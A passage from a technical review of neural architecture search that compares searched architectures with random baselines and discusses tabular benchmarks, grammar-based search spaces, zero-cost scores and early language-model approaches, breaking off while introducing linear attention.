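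Researchers have also applied gradient search to language models. The computation required by standard attention grows with the square of the text's length, while that required by linear attention grows only in proportion to the length. Some models therefore use standard attention in some layers and linear attention in others. *DASH* (2026) chooses the type for each layer with a softmax mixture, as in DARTS, but freezes all the model's weights and trains only the architecture values. Its developers also tried updating the weights during the search and replacing the mixture with a single hard choice per layer. Neither brought a consistent improvement in pilot runs, and both made the search more complicated or less stable. Freezing the weights should also prevent the race that Zhou and colleagues described, since no operation can gain a larger share of the mixture by helping the network train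 faster. The search space is far smaller than that of DARTS because each layer in this setting has just two options, both designed by people.

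## Controlled comparisons with randomly drawn architectures

Very different search strategies found cells of similar quality, which suggests that much of that quality comes from the search space. To test this, researchers draw architectures at random from a search space and train them the same way as those the search returned.

Two baselines use random draws and are easy to confuse. Random sampling trains several random architectures and averages their results, which measures the quality of the search space without any selection. Random search also trains several, but keeps the one with the best validation score. It is itself a search strategy and improves with more draws, whereas more draws only make the random sampling average more precise. A method that beats random sampling selects better than chance, but to justify its complexity it should also beat random search using the same amount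 of compute.

### Random search with early stopping

Early papers compared their methods with very few random architectures. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) reports that the ENAS experiments included one, and the DARTS experiments included 8 for text and 24 for images. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much GPU time as DARTS and stopped training poor candidates early. They first trained each random architecture for one epoch. They then gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this step with the best quarter of those, up to a limit of 300 epochs.

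On CIFAR-10, this reached a test error of 2.85%, compared with the published 2.89% for ENAS. The two are effectively equal, since the difference is four images in a test set of 10,000. DARTS stayed slightly ahead with 2.76%. On Penn Treebank, the program tried more than 300 architectures in two GPU-days, and the best had a test perplexity of 56.4. The older random baseline tried only eight architectures with the same compute and reached 59.4. Early stopping therefore reduced the gap between random search and DARTS (55.7) from 3.7 to 0.7.

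Li and Talwalkar also combined random search with shared weights. They trained a supernet on a different random architecture at each step, used it to score 2,000 random architectures, and trained the best one from scratch. The best network from four such trials had a test perplexity of 55.5, slightly better than DARTS, but a repeat with new random seeds gave 56.5, slightly worse. They had also tuned the search settings, so the method was less simple than the name "random search" suggests. Tuning lowered the average validation perplexity over four trials from 65.9 to 64.7, but with the new seeds it was 65.4, so more than half of that gain may have been luck. A hand-designed network reached a test perplexity of 54.4, better than any of these searches.

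The same paper examined 12 conference papers from 2018 and 2019 that introduced new search methods. To repeat a result exactly, one needs the code for the search and the final training, a record of any tuning between them, and the random seeds. Six of the 12 papers released both kinds of code and five released neither. None released the seeds, so nobody could reproduce any of their results exactly.

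### Eight methods against the average architecture

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, used random sampling instead. They tested eight search methods, including DARTS and ENAS, on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran the search eight times, drew eight random architectures from the same search space, and trained all 16 with that method's own recipe. They then calculated the relative improvement

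$$RI = 100\times\frac{Acc_m-Acc_r}{Acc_r}$$

where $Acc_m$ is the average accuracy of the searched architectures and $Acc_r$ that of the random ones. If the random architectures average 97.0% and the searched ones 97.5%, RI is about 0.52. Because both groups share a search space and a training recipe, a method gets no credit for either.

| Dataset | Lowest RI (%) | Highest RI (%) | Methods below the random average |
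|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | -0.48 | 0.74 | 1 of 8 |
| CIFAR-100 | -3.44 | 2.87 | 4 of 8 |
| Sport8 (sports scenes) | -2.05 | 0.67 | 3 of 8 |
| MIT67 (indoor scenes) | -1.53 | 2.00 | 2 of 8 |
| Flowers102 (flower species) | -2.48 | 1.47 | 3 of 8 |

In 13 of the 40 combinations, the search did worse than drawing architectures at random. Only PDARTS, a variant of DARTS, beat the random average on all five datasets. CNAS had the largest gain on CIFAR-10 but was below the random average on the other four datasets. Yang and colleagues suspect that the methods' settings caused the poor results, since most developers had tuned those settings on CIFAR-10.

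The formula makes gains at high accuracy look small. Raising accuracy from 97.0% to 97.5% gives an RI of only 0.52 but removes a sixth of the errors. Even so, a method that selects well should not lose to the average architecture in a third of the cases.

To see how much room there was for improvement, Yang and colleagues fully trained 214 random architectures from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. No search could have gained much more than half a point over the average of this sample. With this spread, keeping the best of eight random architectures would gain about 0.3 points, partly by luck, which is close to the RI of 0.32 that DARTS had on this dataset.

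They then replaced the operations with a deliberately poor set, including plain convolutions of up to 11×11, and trained 56 random architectures from the new space. Accuracy fell by only 0.18 points, so the list of operations hardly mattered either. The number of cells in the stack, which people set by hand, had a much larger effect.

Differences this small are also hard to measure. Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice with different random seeds, and the two rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.48, which means about 74% of the pairs kept their order, compared with 50% by chance. A second seed changed an architecture's accuracy by 0.13 points on average. If this noise is roughly normal, seeds account for about a quarter of the variance among the 214 architectures, so most of the spread reflects real differences.

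They compared the rankings of another 32 architectures at two depths and found a tau of 0.54, with some architectures moving by as many as 18 places. They take this as evidence that a search on a shallow network misranks candidates for a deep one. But changing only the seed disturbed the ranking just as much, so this experiment can't show that depth itself has an effect.

### What the training recipe contributes

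Yang and colleagues also trained eight random DARTS architectures with ten different training recipes. The simplest was 600 epochs without any special techniques. The most elaborate ran for 1,500 epochs and added two kinds of image augmentation, extra outputs in the middle of the network, random removal of paths during training, and more channels per layer. Accuracy differed by over 3 points between the two, while the best search method had gained only 0.69 points over random sampling on CIFAR-10. The best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15% with the elaborate recipe, 0.25 points below the record at the time. Not all of the 3 points come from training, because adding channels changes the network's width, which is part of the architecture, although the width was chosen by people rather than by a search.

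The training recipe matters just as much for networks with randomly generated wiring. In the cells of earlier searches, every internal node combined exactly two inputs, a rule that people had built into the search space. Xie, Kirillov and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition*, dropped this rule and used random-graph models to wire the network. One of these models places the nodes in a ring, links each to its four nearest neighbours, then redirects each link to a random node with 75% probability. Every node applies the same type of convolution, and no search chooses between wirings. One such network reached 74.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 74.0% for NASNet-A and 74.5% for AmoebaNet-A, though each group had used its own training recipe.

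An unofficial re-implementation from 2019 got 62.6% from the same kind of network, then 69.2% after a change of training recipe. Another programmer, who copied the original training strategy, came close to the published figure. Programming mistakes may explain part of this 12-point range, but the random wiring evidently needed a good recipe to do well. Xie and colleagues concluded that researchers should work on better network generators, the rules that produce wirings. People would then have to design these rules instead of the wirings.

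People also misattribute gains from networks designed by hand. In June 2025, the company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a network with 27 million weights in which a slow planning module alternates with a fast working module. Sapient reported 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few example grids, and attributed this score to the two-level architecture. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, tested that explanation by removing and replacing parts of the system (*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, 2025). When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, without further tuning, the score came within about 5 points of HRM's. HRM also used more computation, which may explain some of the gap.

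An outer loop that feeds the model's answer back to it for correction made a much larger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. The loop mattered mainly during training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had one pass at test time. The loop is arguably part of the architecture, but not the part Sapient had credited. Augmenting the puzzles, for example by rotating them or swapping colours, also helped a lot. ARC Prize attributes most of the performance to training on the example grids that come with the test puzzles, since a model trained on those alone still reached 31%.

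### How shared weights hide the value of a search

If a search does no better than chance, either the search space contains no architectures much better than a random one or the search fails to find them. In *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these explanations. They first ran DARTS, ENAS and NAO ten times each in the usual large spaces and compared the results with ten random architectures given the same final training. (NAO learns to predict a candidate's accuracy from its description.)

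On Penn Treebank, the random architectures averaged a validation perplexity of 60.13, better than DARTS (60.61) and NAO (61.99) and close to ENAS (59.88). The best single cell in the whole experiment was random. On CIFAR-10, random architectures averaged 96.44% accuracy, DARTS 96.62%, ENAS 96.79% and NAO 96.86%. The ENAS and NAO gains on CIFAR-10 are under half a percentage point but probably real, since t-tests by Yu and colleagues give p-values of 0.01 or less for both. Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling.

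Yu and colleagues then tested search spaces small enough to measure the performance of every architecture. One space had 32 recurrent cells, and they trained each cell ten times. None of the three search methods ever found the best cell, and DARTS never found any of the best five. The researchers also trained the 32 cells with shared weights and compared the resulting ranking with the true one. Kendall's tau averaged -0.004 over ten runs, which means that, on average, the two rankings were almost completely uncorrelated.

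For image networks, "Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search" used NAS-Bench-101, a published table of 423,624 small cells with their accuracies after full training. In the largest search space, the ranking by shared-weight scores agreed only weakly with the ranking by accuracy after full training (Kendall's tau of 0.195). The study then reran the search algorithms ENAS and NAO with accuracies from the table instead of shared-weight scores.

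| Method | Scores during the search | Average accuracy of ten runs | True rank of the best result | Chance of beating random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENAS | shared weights | 91.83% | 96,939 | 7% |
| NAO | shared weights | 92.59% | 19,552 | 62% |
| DARTS | shared weights | 92.21% | 57,079 | 24% |
| ENAS | full training | 93.54% | 4,610 | 90% |
| NAO | full training | 93.08% | 3,543 | 92% |

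The last column is the chance that the best of a method's ten results beats the best of ten random cells. For NAO with shared weights, a random cell has a 4.6% chance (19,552/423,624) of ranking at least as high as the method's best result. The chance that all ten random cells rank lower is therefore $(1-0.046)^{10}$, or about 62%.

ENAS with shared weights averages 91.83%, which beats random sampling's average of 90.93% across the whole space, but it would almost certainly lose to random search, so the two baselines should be kept separate. The comparison with random sampling also favors the search methods because it allows only one random cell per run. For a different set of image spaces, *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (2020) estimates that a single weight-sharing run uses as much compute as training 15 to 30 random networks.

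With reliable scores, both methods beat random search about nine times out of ten. So the search strategies worked, and much of their failure came from unreliable scores. Later studies also found that shared-weight scores are unstable. *Fitting the Search Space of Weight-sharing NAS with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020) ranked 10,000 candidates with a supernet after 150 epochs of training, then again after another tenth of an epoch. The two rankings had a tau of only 0.547. In *Deeper Insights into Weight Sharing in Neural Architecture Search* (2020), the candidate ranked first using shared weights was typically only 15th to 19th in the true ranking.

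At least one search from this period did outperform random sampling. *Template-Based Automatic Search of Compact Semantic Segmentation Architectures* (2019) describes a search for networks that label every pixel of an image. The researchers compared 20 architectures from a trained controller with 20 random ones, and the controller's architectures scored reliably higher after both short and longer training. Each candidate in this search had its own short training run, and the rankings after short training agreed well with those after longer training.

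### Why a narrow space cannot settle the question

These studies support the argument that the people who designed the DARTS search space and the training recipe deserve most of the credit for the results. In that space, the average architecture scores about half a point below the best of 214, the choice of operations hardly matters, and the training recipe improves results several times as much as the search does.

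This is convincing for the DARTS space, but it doesn't extend to search in general. A search can improve on random sampling by at most the difference between the best architecture in the space and the average one. That difference was about 0.5 points among the 214 DARTS architectures and 4.1 points in NAS-Bench-101, where ENAS with reliable scores gained 2.6 of the 4.1 points. Search can help much more in a space where most architectures are bad. Yang and colleagues hoped for spaces that could produce both good and bad designs.

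Such spaces now exist, and several use a grammar. A context-free grammar is a set of rules for replacing symbols with other symbols until only final ones are left, much as a sentence can expand into a noun phrase and a verb phrase and then into words. Schrodi, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *Construction of Hierarchical Neural Architecture Search Spaces based on Context-free Grammars*, introduced grammars as a way to define search spaces. Ericsson, Espinosa and colleagues (2024), in *einspace*, used one to put convolutional networks, transformers and several other families into a single space. Its central rule is

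$$M \to M\,M \;\mid\; B\,M\,A \;\mid\; P\,M\,R \;\mid\; C$$

where $M$ is a module, meaning any piece of network with one input and one output. A module can become two modules in a row ($M\,M$). It can also split its input into branches, process them and merge the results ($B\,M\,A$), or rearrange the data, process it and rearrange it again ($P\,M\,R$). The last option is a single computation ($C$), such as a linear layer, a normalization, a ReLU or a softmax.

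For example, a convolution with a skip connection starts as $B\,M_1\,M_2\,A$, where $B$ copies the input and $A$ adds the two branches. $M_2$ becomes the identity, and $M_1$ becomes two modules. The first module expands to $P\,M\,R$, where $P$ cuts the image into small patches, $M$ applies one linear layer to every patch, and $R$ puts the results back in the shape of an image. Together these steps are a convolution. The second module becomes a normalization and a ReLU. If the merging step multiplies the branches instead of adding them, and a softmax follows, the same grammar can produce the attention mechanism of a transformer. The program also tracks the shape of the data and rules out steps that would not fit together.

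Since modules can contain modules, the space is infinite, and a random expansion might never end. Ericsson and colleagues prevent this by setting the probability $p$ of choosing $C$ high enough. The other three options are equally likely. The first creates two new modules. The second creates two if there are two branches and one if there are four or eight (which all share a design), or 4/3 on average. The third creates one. A module therefore produces

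$$\frac{1-p}{3}\left(2+\frac{4}{3}+1\right)=\frac{13}{9}(1-p)$$

new modules on average. Expansion is certain to end if this number is below 1, which requires $p>4/13$, or about 0.31. They chose 0.32, and the random networks had anywhere from two operations to 3,000.

Many of these networks are useless. *Towards Code-Oriented LM Embeddings for Surrogate-Assisted Neural Architecture Search* (2026) shows one network sampled from einspace. The network makes four copies of an image, cuts each into 256 patches, applies two linear layers to every patch and joins the results. It has no activation function, so it is equivalent to a single linear operation, however long it trains. This can't happen in the DARTS space, because its designers built a ReLU into every convolution.

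### What search adds in einspace

Ericsson and colleagues tested einspace on eight classification tasks, most of them unlike ordinary photo recognition. One task is to identify the language of a few words, and another is to predict the winner of a chess game from a late position. They searched einspace with the regularized evolution of Real and colleagues, which mutates an architecture by picking a point in its derivation and expanding it again at random. The figures for the DARTS space come from an earlier study of the same tasks.

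| Search space | Method | Average accuracy on eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | ResNet-18, designed by people | 72.55% |
| DARTS | random search | 80.41% |
| DARTS | PC-DARTS, a gradient search | 80.30% |
| einspace | random sampling | 26.33% |
| einspace | random search | 59.76% |
| einspace | evolution from random architectures | 63.70% |
| einspace | evolution from ResNet-18 | 78.17% |

In the DARTS space, gradient search again did no better than random search. In einspace, random search, which keeps the best of the architectures it samples, scored 33 points above random sampling, which makes no selection. This suggests that the earlier finding depended on how narrow the DARTS space is.

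It is less clear that a clever search strategy helps. Ericsson and colleagues conclude that the strategy matters more in a space like einspace, because evolution did much better than random search on several datasets. Evolution's average score was 4 points higher, but the gain came almost entirely from two puzzles built from handwritten digits, where it scored 17 and 28 points higher. It did worse than random search on four of the eight tasks and about equally well on another. The published results don't report how much scores varied between repeated runs, so some of these differences could be chance.

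Starting from a good network helped far more. When evolution began with ResNet-18, it improved on that network in all eight tasks, by 5.6 points on average. When it began with random architectures, it ended 9 points below ResNet-18. The average for the DARTS space is still higher than either, but only because of one task made from CIFAR-10 images, where DARTS cells reached about 91% and the evolved ResNet-18 reached 61%. Without that task, evolution from ResNet-18 averages 80.7% and random search in the DARTS space averages 78.9%. Results in einspace still depend heavily on human knowledge, but it enters through the starting architecture instead of the search space.

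The number of architectures in a space matters less than their variety. Ericsson and colleagues also ran evolution in a grammar space from Schrodi and colleagues that has about $10^{446}$ architectures, all convolutional. Starting from random architectures, evolution reached 74.72%, 11 points more than in einspace. The same results contain another exception to the 2019 findings, in the space of Bonsai-Net, a method that prunes a large network. That space doesn't use a grammar, yet random search averaged 49.43% in it and Bonsai-Net 80.41%, a gain of 31 points from the search strategy.

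### Comparisons since 2025

More recently, Qin, Kadlecová and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the search strategy in wide spaces. In *Transferrable Surrogates in Expressive Neural Architecture Search Spaces*, they trained models to predict how well an architecture from a grammar space will perform, so that the search can skip poor candidates. They report that in searches with three random seeds, a predictor based on the language model BERT did best and gave consistent improvements on most datasets. A better strategy can therefore help in these spaces, even if plain evolution has a mixed record against random search.

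*Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations* (Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues, 2026) extended einspace to models that predict the next item in a sequence. The new grammar tracks which values contain information about later items and prevents the network from using those values. Each evolutionary search tried 1,000 candidates, and every final network had fewer weights than the hand-designed ones it was compared with. On six small artificial tasks, such as copying and recall, three searches from scratch averaged 83.9%, 66% and 65%, compared with 87.9% for a transformer and 84.2% for Mamba, a recurrent design. On a harder version with less training data, each of the three searches averaged between 42% and 58%, above the transformer's 24% but below Mamba's 63%.

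The results on text were mixed. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, searches from scratch found architectures with an average perplexity of 6.11, about the same as a transformer modelled on GPT-2 (6.14). Searches that started from this transformer improved it to 5.66. On a larger set of children's stories, searches from scratch reached 18.36, much worse than the transformer's 9.00, and starting from the transformer did not improve it (9.12).

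Searching from scratch thus worked better than it had in the original einspace, where it rarely beat hand-designed networks. But Woehrle and colleagues compare their networks only with human designs, not with random architectures from the same grammar. A fifth of the candidates in their searches were random draws, and the three searches on the easier tasks differed by 18 points. Without a random search of 1,000 candidates, nobody can tell how much of the best result is due to evolution and how much to trying many architectures and keeping the best one.

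## What tables of fully trained architectures show

Comparing a search with random search means training many extra networks, and repeating the comparison with new seeds multiplies that number. A tabular benchmark removes most of this work. Its developers train every architecture in a small search space and publish the results, so other researchers can look up a network's accuracy instead of training it. *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) was the first large table of this kind. Building it took over 100 years of processor time on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

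A search on the table works as usual, except that a lookup replaces each training run. The program picks one of three recorded runs at random, which keeps the scores noisy, and adds that run's training time to a simulated clock. When the simulated time runs out, the researchers look up the average test accuracy of the architecture with the best validation score. Ying and colleagues ran each search method 500 times, which would have taken more than 900 TPU-years without the table.

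### Encoding cells and removing duplicates

NAS-Bench-101 puts the operations on the nodes. A cell has up to seven nodes, including the input and output, and up to nine edges. Each node in between is a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution or a 3×3 max-pooling. The encoding consists of a 7×7 matrix, in which a 1 in row $i$ and column $j$ means an edge from node $i$ to node $j$, and a list of five operations. Edges only run forwards, which leaves 21 free entries in the matrix and

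$$2^{21}\times3^5\approx510\text{ million}$$

possible encodings. Many are invalid, because they have too many edges or no path from input to output. Many others describe the same computation. Suppose the input feeds a convolution and a pooling, and both feed the output. The convolution can be node 2 and the pooling node 3, or the other way round. The two matrices and lists may look different, but the graphs are isomorphic, meaning that renumbering the nodes turns one into the other.

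Ying and colleagues deleted nodes that lie on no path from input to output, then computed a hash, a short code, for each cell. The algorithm labels each node with its operation and repeatedly updates the label using those of the neighbouring nodes. The hash doesn't depend on how the nodes are numbered, so both versions of the example get the same one. Removing duplicates left the 423,624 distinct cells in the table. Ying and colleagues trained each cell three times at each of four lengths (4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs), which made over 5 million networks in all.

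Weight-sharing methods such as DARTS have trouble with the limit of nine edges because nothing in them keeps the final cell within it. NAS-Bench-201 therefore allows every combination of its five operations on six edges, which gives 15,625 cells. Dong and Yang trained all of them on three image datasets, although only 6,466 are distinct after accounting for skip connections and zero operations. They trained 7,785 cells three times, 1,621 twice and 6,219 once. Weight-sharing methods still have to train their own supernet, which takes hours, and use the table only to look up the final result. A successor, *NATS-Bench* (2020), adds a search space in which networks differ in size instead of wiring.

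### Predicting the accuracy of untrained architectures

The DARTS space is too large for a full table. Zela, Siems and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate NAS Benchmarks*, trained about 60,000 of its architectures and fitted models that predict the accuracy of the rest. The resulting benchmark, NAS-Bench-301, works like a table, but each lookup returns a predicted accuracy. On architectures not used for fitting, the best model explained 89% of the variance in accuracy.

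These predictions can be more accurate than measurements from a single training run. On NAS-Bench-101, Zela and colleagues treated one of each cell's three runs as the table entry and the average of the other two as the true accuracy. The table entries were off by 0.45 percentage points on average. A graph neural network fitted to the same single runs was off by 0.34, because similar cells have similar accuracies and the model averages out some of the noise. It needed only about 21,500 cells, or 5% of the table, to be as accurate as the table entries. In the DARTS space, the error was 0.14 points for a single training run and 0.11 for the graph network, although one of the other models did slightly worse than the single run.

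### How close the best architectures are to each other

Most cells in NAS-Bench-101 exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best averages 94.32%, while a cell modelled on the human-designed ResNet reaches 93.12%. Eleven other cells are within two standard errors of the best, so three runs per cell are too few to tell which of the twelve is best. Including duplicates, these twelve cells make up only 11,570 of the 510 million encodings, so a random draw finds one about once in 44,000 tries.

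Finding a good architecture is therefore easy, but finding the best one is hard. The results on NAS-Bench-201 show the same pattern. Every search below ran on CIFAR-10, and the researchers then looked up the chosen cell's accuracy on both datasets. The ± figures are standard deviations across runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 93.70% ± 0.36 | 71.04% ± 1.07 |
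| Regularized evolution | 93.92% ± 0.30 | 71.84% ± 0.99 |
| REINFORCE | 93.85% ± 0.37 | 71.71% ± 1.09 |
| ENAS | 53.89% ± 0.58 | 13.96% ± 2.33 |
| DARTS | 54.30% ± 0.00 | 15.61% ± 0.00 |
| ResNet cell, designed by people | 93.97% | 70.86% |
| Best cell in the table | 94.37% | 73.51% |

Regularized evolution beats random search by 0.22 points on CIFAR-10. With 500 runs of each, this difference is real, but smaller than the variation between runs. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a single run of random search would beat a single run of evolution about a third of the time, so a paper that compares one run of each could easily rank them in the wrong order. The ResNet cell did better on CIFAR-10 than the average result of any of the ten methods Dong and Yang tested.

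DARTS collapsed to a cell made only of skip connections, possibly because its settings were chosen for a different search space. The shares it learned had a correlation of less than 0.1 with true accuracy, which supports Wang and colleagues' argument that the shares are not a ranking. A small programming choice can also decide whether a supernet's scores are usable. For SETN, another weight-sharing method, the correlation between shared-weight accuracy and true accuracy was 0.90 when the normalization layers used averages from the current batch of images and 0.09 when they used stored averages.

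Good search strategies save time when the scores are reliable. On NAS-Bench-101, regularized evolution overtook random search after about 25 networks' worth of training and reached random search's final result about five times sooner. It also did better than a version that removes the least accurate network instead of the oldest, as Real and colleagues had found in most of their experiments.

The tables also show how far one can trust short training. Among the top 10% of cells in NAS-Bench-101, the rank correlation between accuracy after 36 epochs and after 108 was only 0.365. A shorter run can weed out bad cells but ranks the best ones poorly. The learning rate schedule matters too. On NAS-Bench-201, accuracy after a 12-epoch run in which the learning rate fell to zero had a correlation of 0.91 with final validation accuracy. Stopping the full 200-epoch run halfway, while the learning rate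 was still high, gave a correlation of only 0.79 despite eight times as much training.

### From one table or task to another

Evolution, REINFORCE and random search finish in the same order on both tables, but such rankings can change with how the cells are encoded. Ying and colleagues tried a second encoding of the same cells, which gives each possible edge a number and keeps the edges with the highest numbers. TPE, a method that models which choices tend to give good results, had done no better than random search with the first encoding, but with the second it beat two methods that had been among the best. Ying and colleagues had tuned those two methods for the first encoding, so their settings may explain part of the change.

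Local search, the strategy in the three-node example, had done well on small tables, but an earlier study found that it did badly in the DARTS space after 11.8 GPU-days. Zela and colleagues reproduced this result in seconds with their surrogate, then simulated a search ten times longer. Local search went from worse than random search to one of the best methods, and a real run confirmed the prediction, so the earlier conclusion held only for short searches.

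All these results come from recognizing small photographs. In *NAS-Bench-360*, Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021) assembled ten tasks from different fields and trained all 15,625 cells of NAS-Bench-201 on two of them. The two tasks were recognizing hand gestures from electrical signals in muscles (NinaPro) and predicting the final state of a fluid (Darcy Flow). The cells' rankings on the three image datasets agree well, but their ranking on CIFAR-100 was uncorrelated with their ranking on either of these tasks. A cell that ranks high on photographs is therefore no better than a random choice for these two tasks. DARTS also failed differently on Darcy Flow, often choosing convolutions instead of collapsing to skip connections.

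Tu and colleagues also compared whole search methods across the ten tasks. GAEA, a variant of DARTS, improved by a median of 14.6% on a Wide ResNet, a standard network designed by humans. It cut the error from 86% to 48% on images projected onto a sphere, but raised it from 6.8% to 17.7% on NinaPro. Someone who uses search on a new task can expect some gain on average but risks getting a much worse network than the standard one.

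*Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets* (Geada, Towers and colleagues, 2024) presents eight datasets, known as Unseen NAS, created for a competition in which participants submitted search programs without knowing what data they would run on. The data was shaped like ordinary images, but some of it encoded words, chess positions or music. Ericsson and colleagues later tested einspace on the same eight datasets.

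Each image in the CIFARTile task is a grid of four CIFAR-10 pictures, and the network must predict how many different classes they show. The best of seven standard networks reached 51%, random search in the DARTS space reached 91%, and the gradient search PC-DARTS reached 92%, so the search strategy again added little. Geada and colleagues credit competition entries with the best result on three tasks, but their summary omits random search, which reached 68.8% on the chess task, compared with 63.0% for the best entry.

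A newer table suggests that a network's performance on small photographs is a poor guide even to its performance on larger ones. In *A CNN-ViT Hybrid Architecture Search Benchmark on a Large-Scale Dataset*, Robbiano, Pistilli and Averta (2025) trained 6,561 networks that combine convolutions with attention. They trained each network three times on about half a million ImageNet pictures, which took roughly 338,000 GPU-hours. They then drew 20 networks from the top 15% and trained them on other datasets. The ranking of these networks in the table agreed to some extent with their ranking on full ImageNet, but their rankings on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the 16-pixel version of ImageNet did not correlate positively with the full ImageNet ranking. Twenty networks is a small sample, but the result fits the low correlation among top cells in NAS-Bench-101.

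Testing on corrupted images also changes the ranking. Kendall's tau between accuracy on clean and heavily corrupted images was 0.09, compared with 0.57 for light corruption. In this search space, choosing the network that is most accurate on clean images is almost the same as choosing at random when the images will be heavily corrupted.

### Scoring networks without training them

A zero-cost score rates a network with its initial random weights, usually in a few seconds. SynFlow, a common one, needs no data. It makes all the weights positive, feeds in an input of ones and measures how much each weight contributes to the output. For a simple network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and no biases, the output $R$ and the score $S$ are

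$$R=\mathbf{1}^\top|W_L|\cdots|W_1|\mathbf{1},\qquad S=\sum_{\theta}|\theta|\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial|\theta|}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones and the sum runs over all weights $\theta$.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden nodes and one output. The first hidden node has incoming weights 1 and -2, the second has 1 and 1, and the output node has 2 and -1. If the weights are replaced by their absolute values and both inputs are 1, the hidden nodes have the values 3 and 2, so $R=2\times3+1\times2=8$. The four first-layer weights contribute 2, 4, 1 and 1 to the score, and the two output weights contribute 6 and 2, for a total of 16.

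Adding a third hidden node whose weights are all 1 raises $R$ to 10 and the score to 20. Any extra path from input to output raises the score, even if it doesn't help with the task, so SynFlow tends to favour larger networks. SynFlow also gives a network the same score for every task with inputs and outputs of the same size. The true rankings on CIFAR-100 and NinaPro are uncorrelated, so no single ranking can agree closely with both.

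Scores that use data are also inconsistent. Tu and colleagues tested TE-NAS, which is based on a theory of how very wide networks train. Its error was less than half of GAEA's on Darcy Flow (0.012 against 0.026) but higher on the spherical images (56.9% against 48.2%). They also point out that such a search saves little time overall, because training the final network takes most of the time.

The number of weights is often as good a predictor as these scores. In their table, Robbiano and colleagues found that it predicted accuracy on heavily corrupted and restyled images better than the more complicated scores. On ordinary images, the best predictor was NASWOT, which measures how much an untrained network's activations differ between inputs. On sketches, NASWOT, SynFlow and the gradient-based score SNIP all predicted accuracy better than the number of weights. Searches using NASWOT or SNIP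 also found better networks than searches using the number of weights, even in some cases where the number of weights correlated better with accuracy. This can happen because mistakes at the top of a ranking matter most in a search.

### Small spaces, fixed recipes and leaked answers

A table can cover only a small search space, and even its best entry may be mediocre. The Wide ResNet that Tu and colleagues used reached 76.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, higher than any cell in NAS-Bench-201.

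Each table also uses a single training recipe. Ying and colleagues chose theirs because it worked best on average for 50 random cells. To check whether sharing one recipe distorts the ranking, they used a separate table of small two-layer networks trained with many settings. Ranking these networks under one recipe gave nearly the same order as tuning the recipe for each (a rank correlation of 0.92). This is reassuring, but these simple networks differ from one another much less than the cells in the main table do.

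Researchers can also fit a method to a table, deliberately or not. Dong and Yang warn against rules that favour or penalize particular operations, since anyone can look up which ones the best cells use. For instance, the ResNet cell is the best of its size on CIFAR-10, so a rule about the number of skip connections would help on their table and perhaps nowhere else. Ying and colleagues ask researchers to use the same settings on the table as on other benchmarks. Surrogates have a similar weakness, and Zela and colleagues advise against using a surrogate to test a method that relies on the same kind of predictor. The old tables remain popular despite these limits. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025), a paper on Bayesian optimization, includes NAS-Bench-101 and NAS-Bench-201 among its test problems.

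Language models add another problem, because their training data probably includes the papers about these tables and perhaps the tables themselves. No published work seems to measure how much of this material they have memorized. But even without memorizing any entries, a model could appear to search NAS-Bench-201 successfully by proposing the well-known ResNet cell, which would beat the average result of every method Dong and Yang tested on CIFAR-10.

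One safeguard is to hide the task, as Jeong and colleagues did when they tested their language-model system on seven of the Unseen NAS tasks. They called each one "TASK_X" and gave the model only the input and output shapes, the loss and whether a higher or lower score was better. The model could still examine the data, but it correctly identified only the chess task. The system had the best result on three of these seven tasks, compared with eight of the ten in NAS-Bench-360, where the researchers did not hide the subject. Knowing the subject may have helped, either through memory of published results or through ordinary expertise. But the system also had to beat more earlier methods on the hidden tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of leakage.

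## How language-model agents write new architectures, and what their runs found

In every search described so far, people wrote a list of operations or grammar rules, and a program combined them. A language model that can program doesn't need the list because it writes the network as code. Any file that runs and returns outputs of the right shape is a candidate.

### Architectures as programs

This freedom rules out supernets, which must contain every candidate's parts in advance, because the language model can invent new parts during the search. Each candidate therefore needs its own training run. Comparing graphs no longer finds all duplicates, so some systems use another language model to check whether a proposal repeats an earlier one. Programs can also crash, or contain mistakes that make a network look better than it is.

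The approach began in 2023, within existing search spaces. EvoPrompting used a language model to mutate and combine code in an evolutionary search, and GENIUS had a language model propose cells from NAS-Bench-201. GENIUS did not clearly outperform random search. *EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) lists test errors for GENIUS of 6.21% on CIFAR-10 and 29.09% on CIFAR-100, while random search had averaged 6.30% and 28.96% on the same benchmark.

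Later systems let the model write whole layers or networks. Two of the most detailed accounts concern linear attention, and their results are hard to judge without knowing how it works.

### Linear attention and the delta rule

In standard attention, the network computes three lists of numbers for each position in a text, called a query, a key and a value. To produce the output at one position, it compares that position's query with the keys of all earlier positions and averages their values, giving more weight to better matches. Because the network does this for every position, long texts take a lot of computation to process.

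Linear attention replaces this growing store with a matrix $S$ of fixed size:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}+k_t v_t^\top,\qquad o_t=S_t^\top q_t$$

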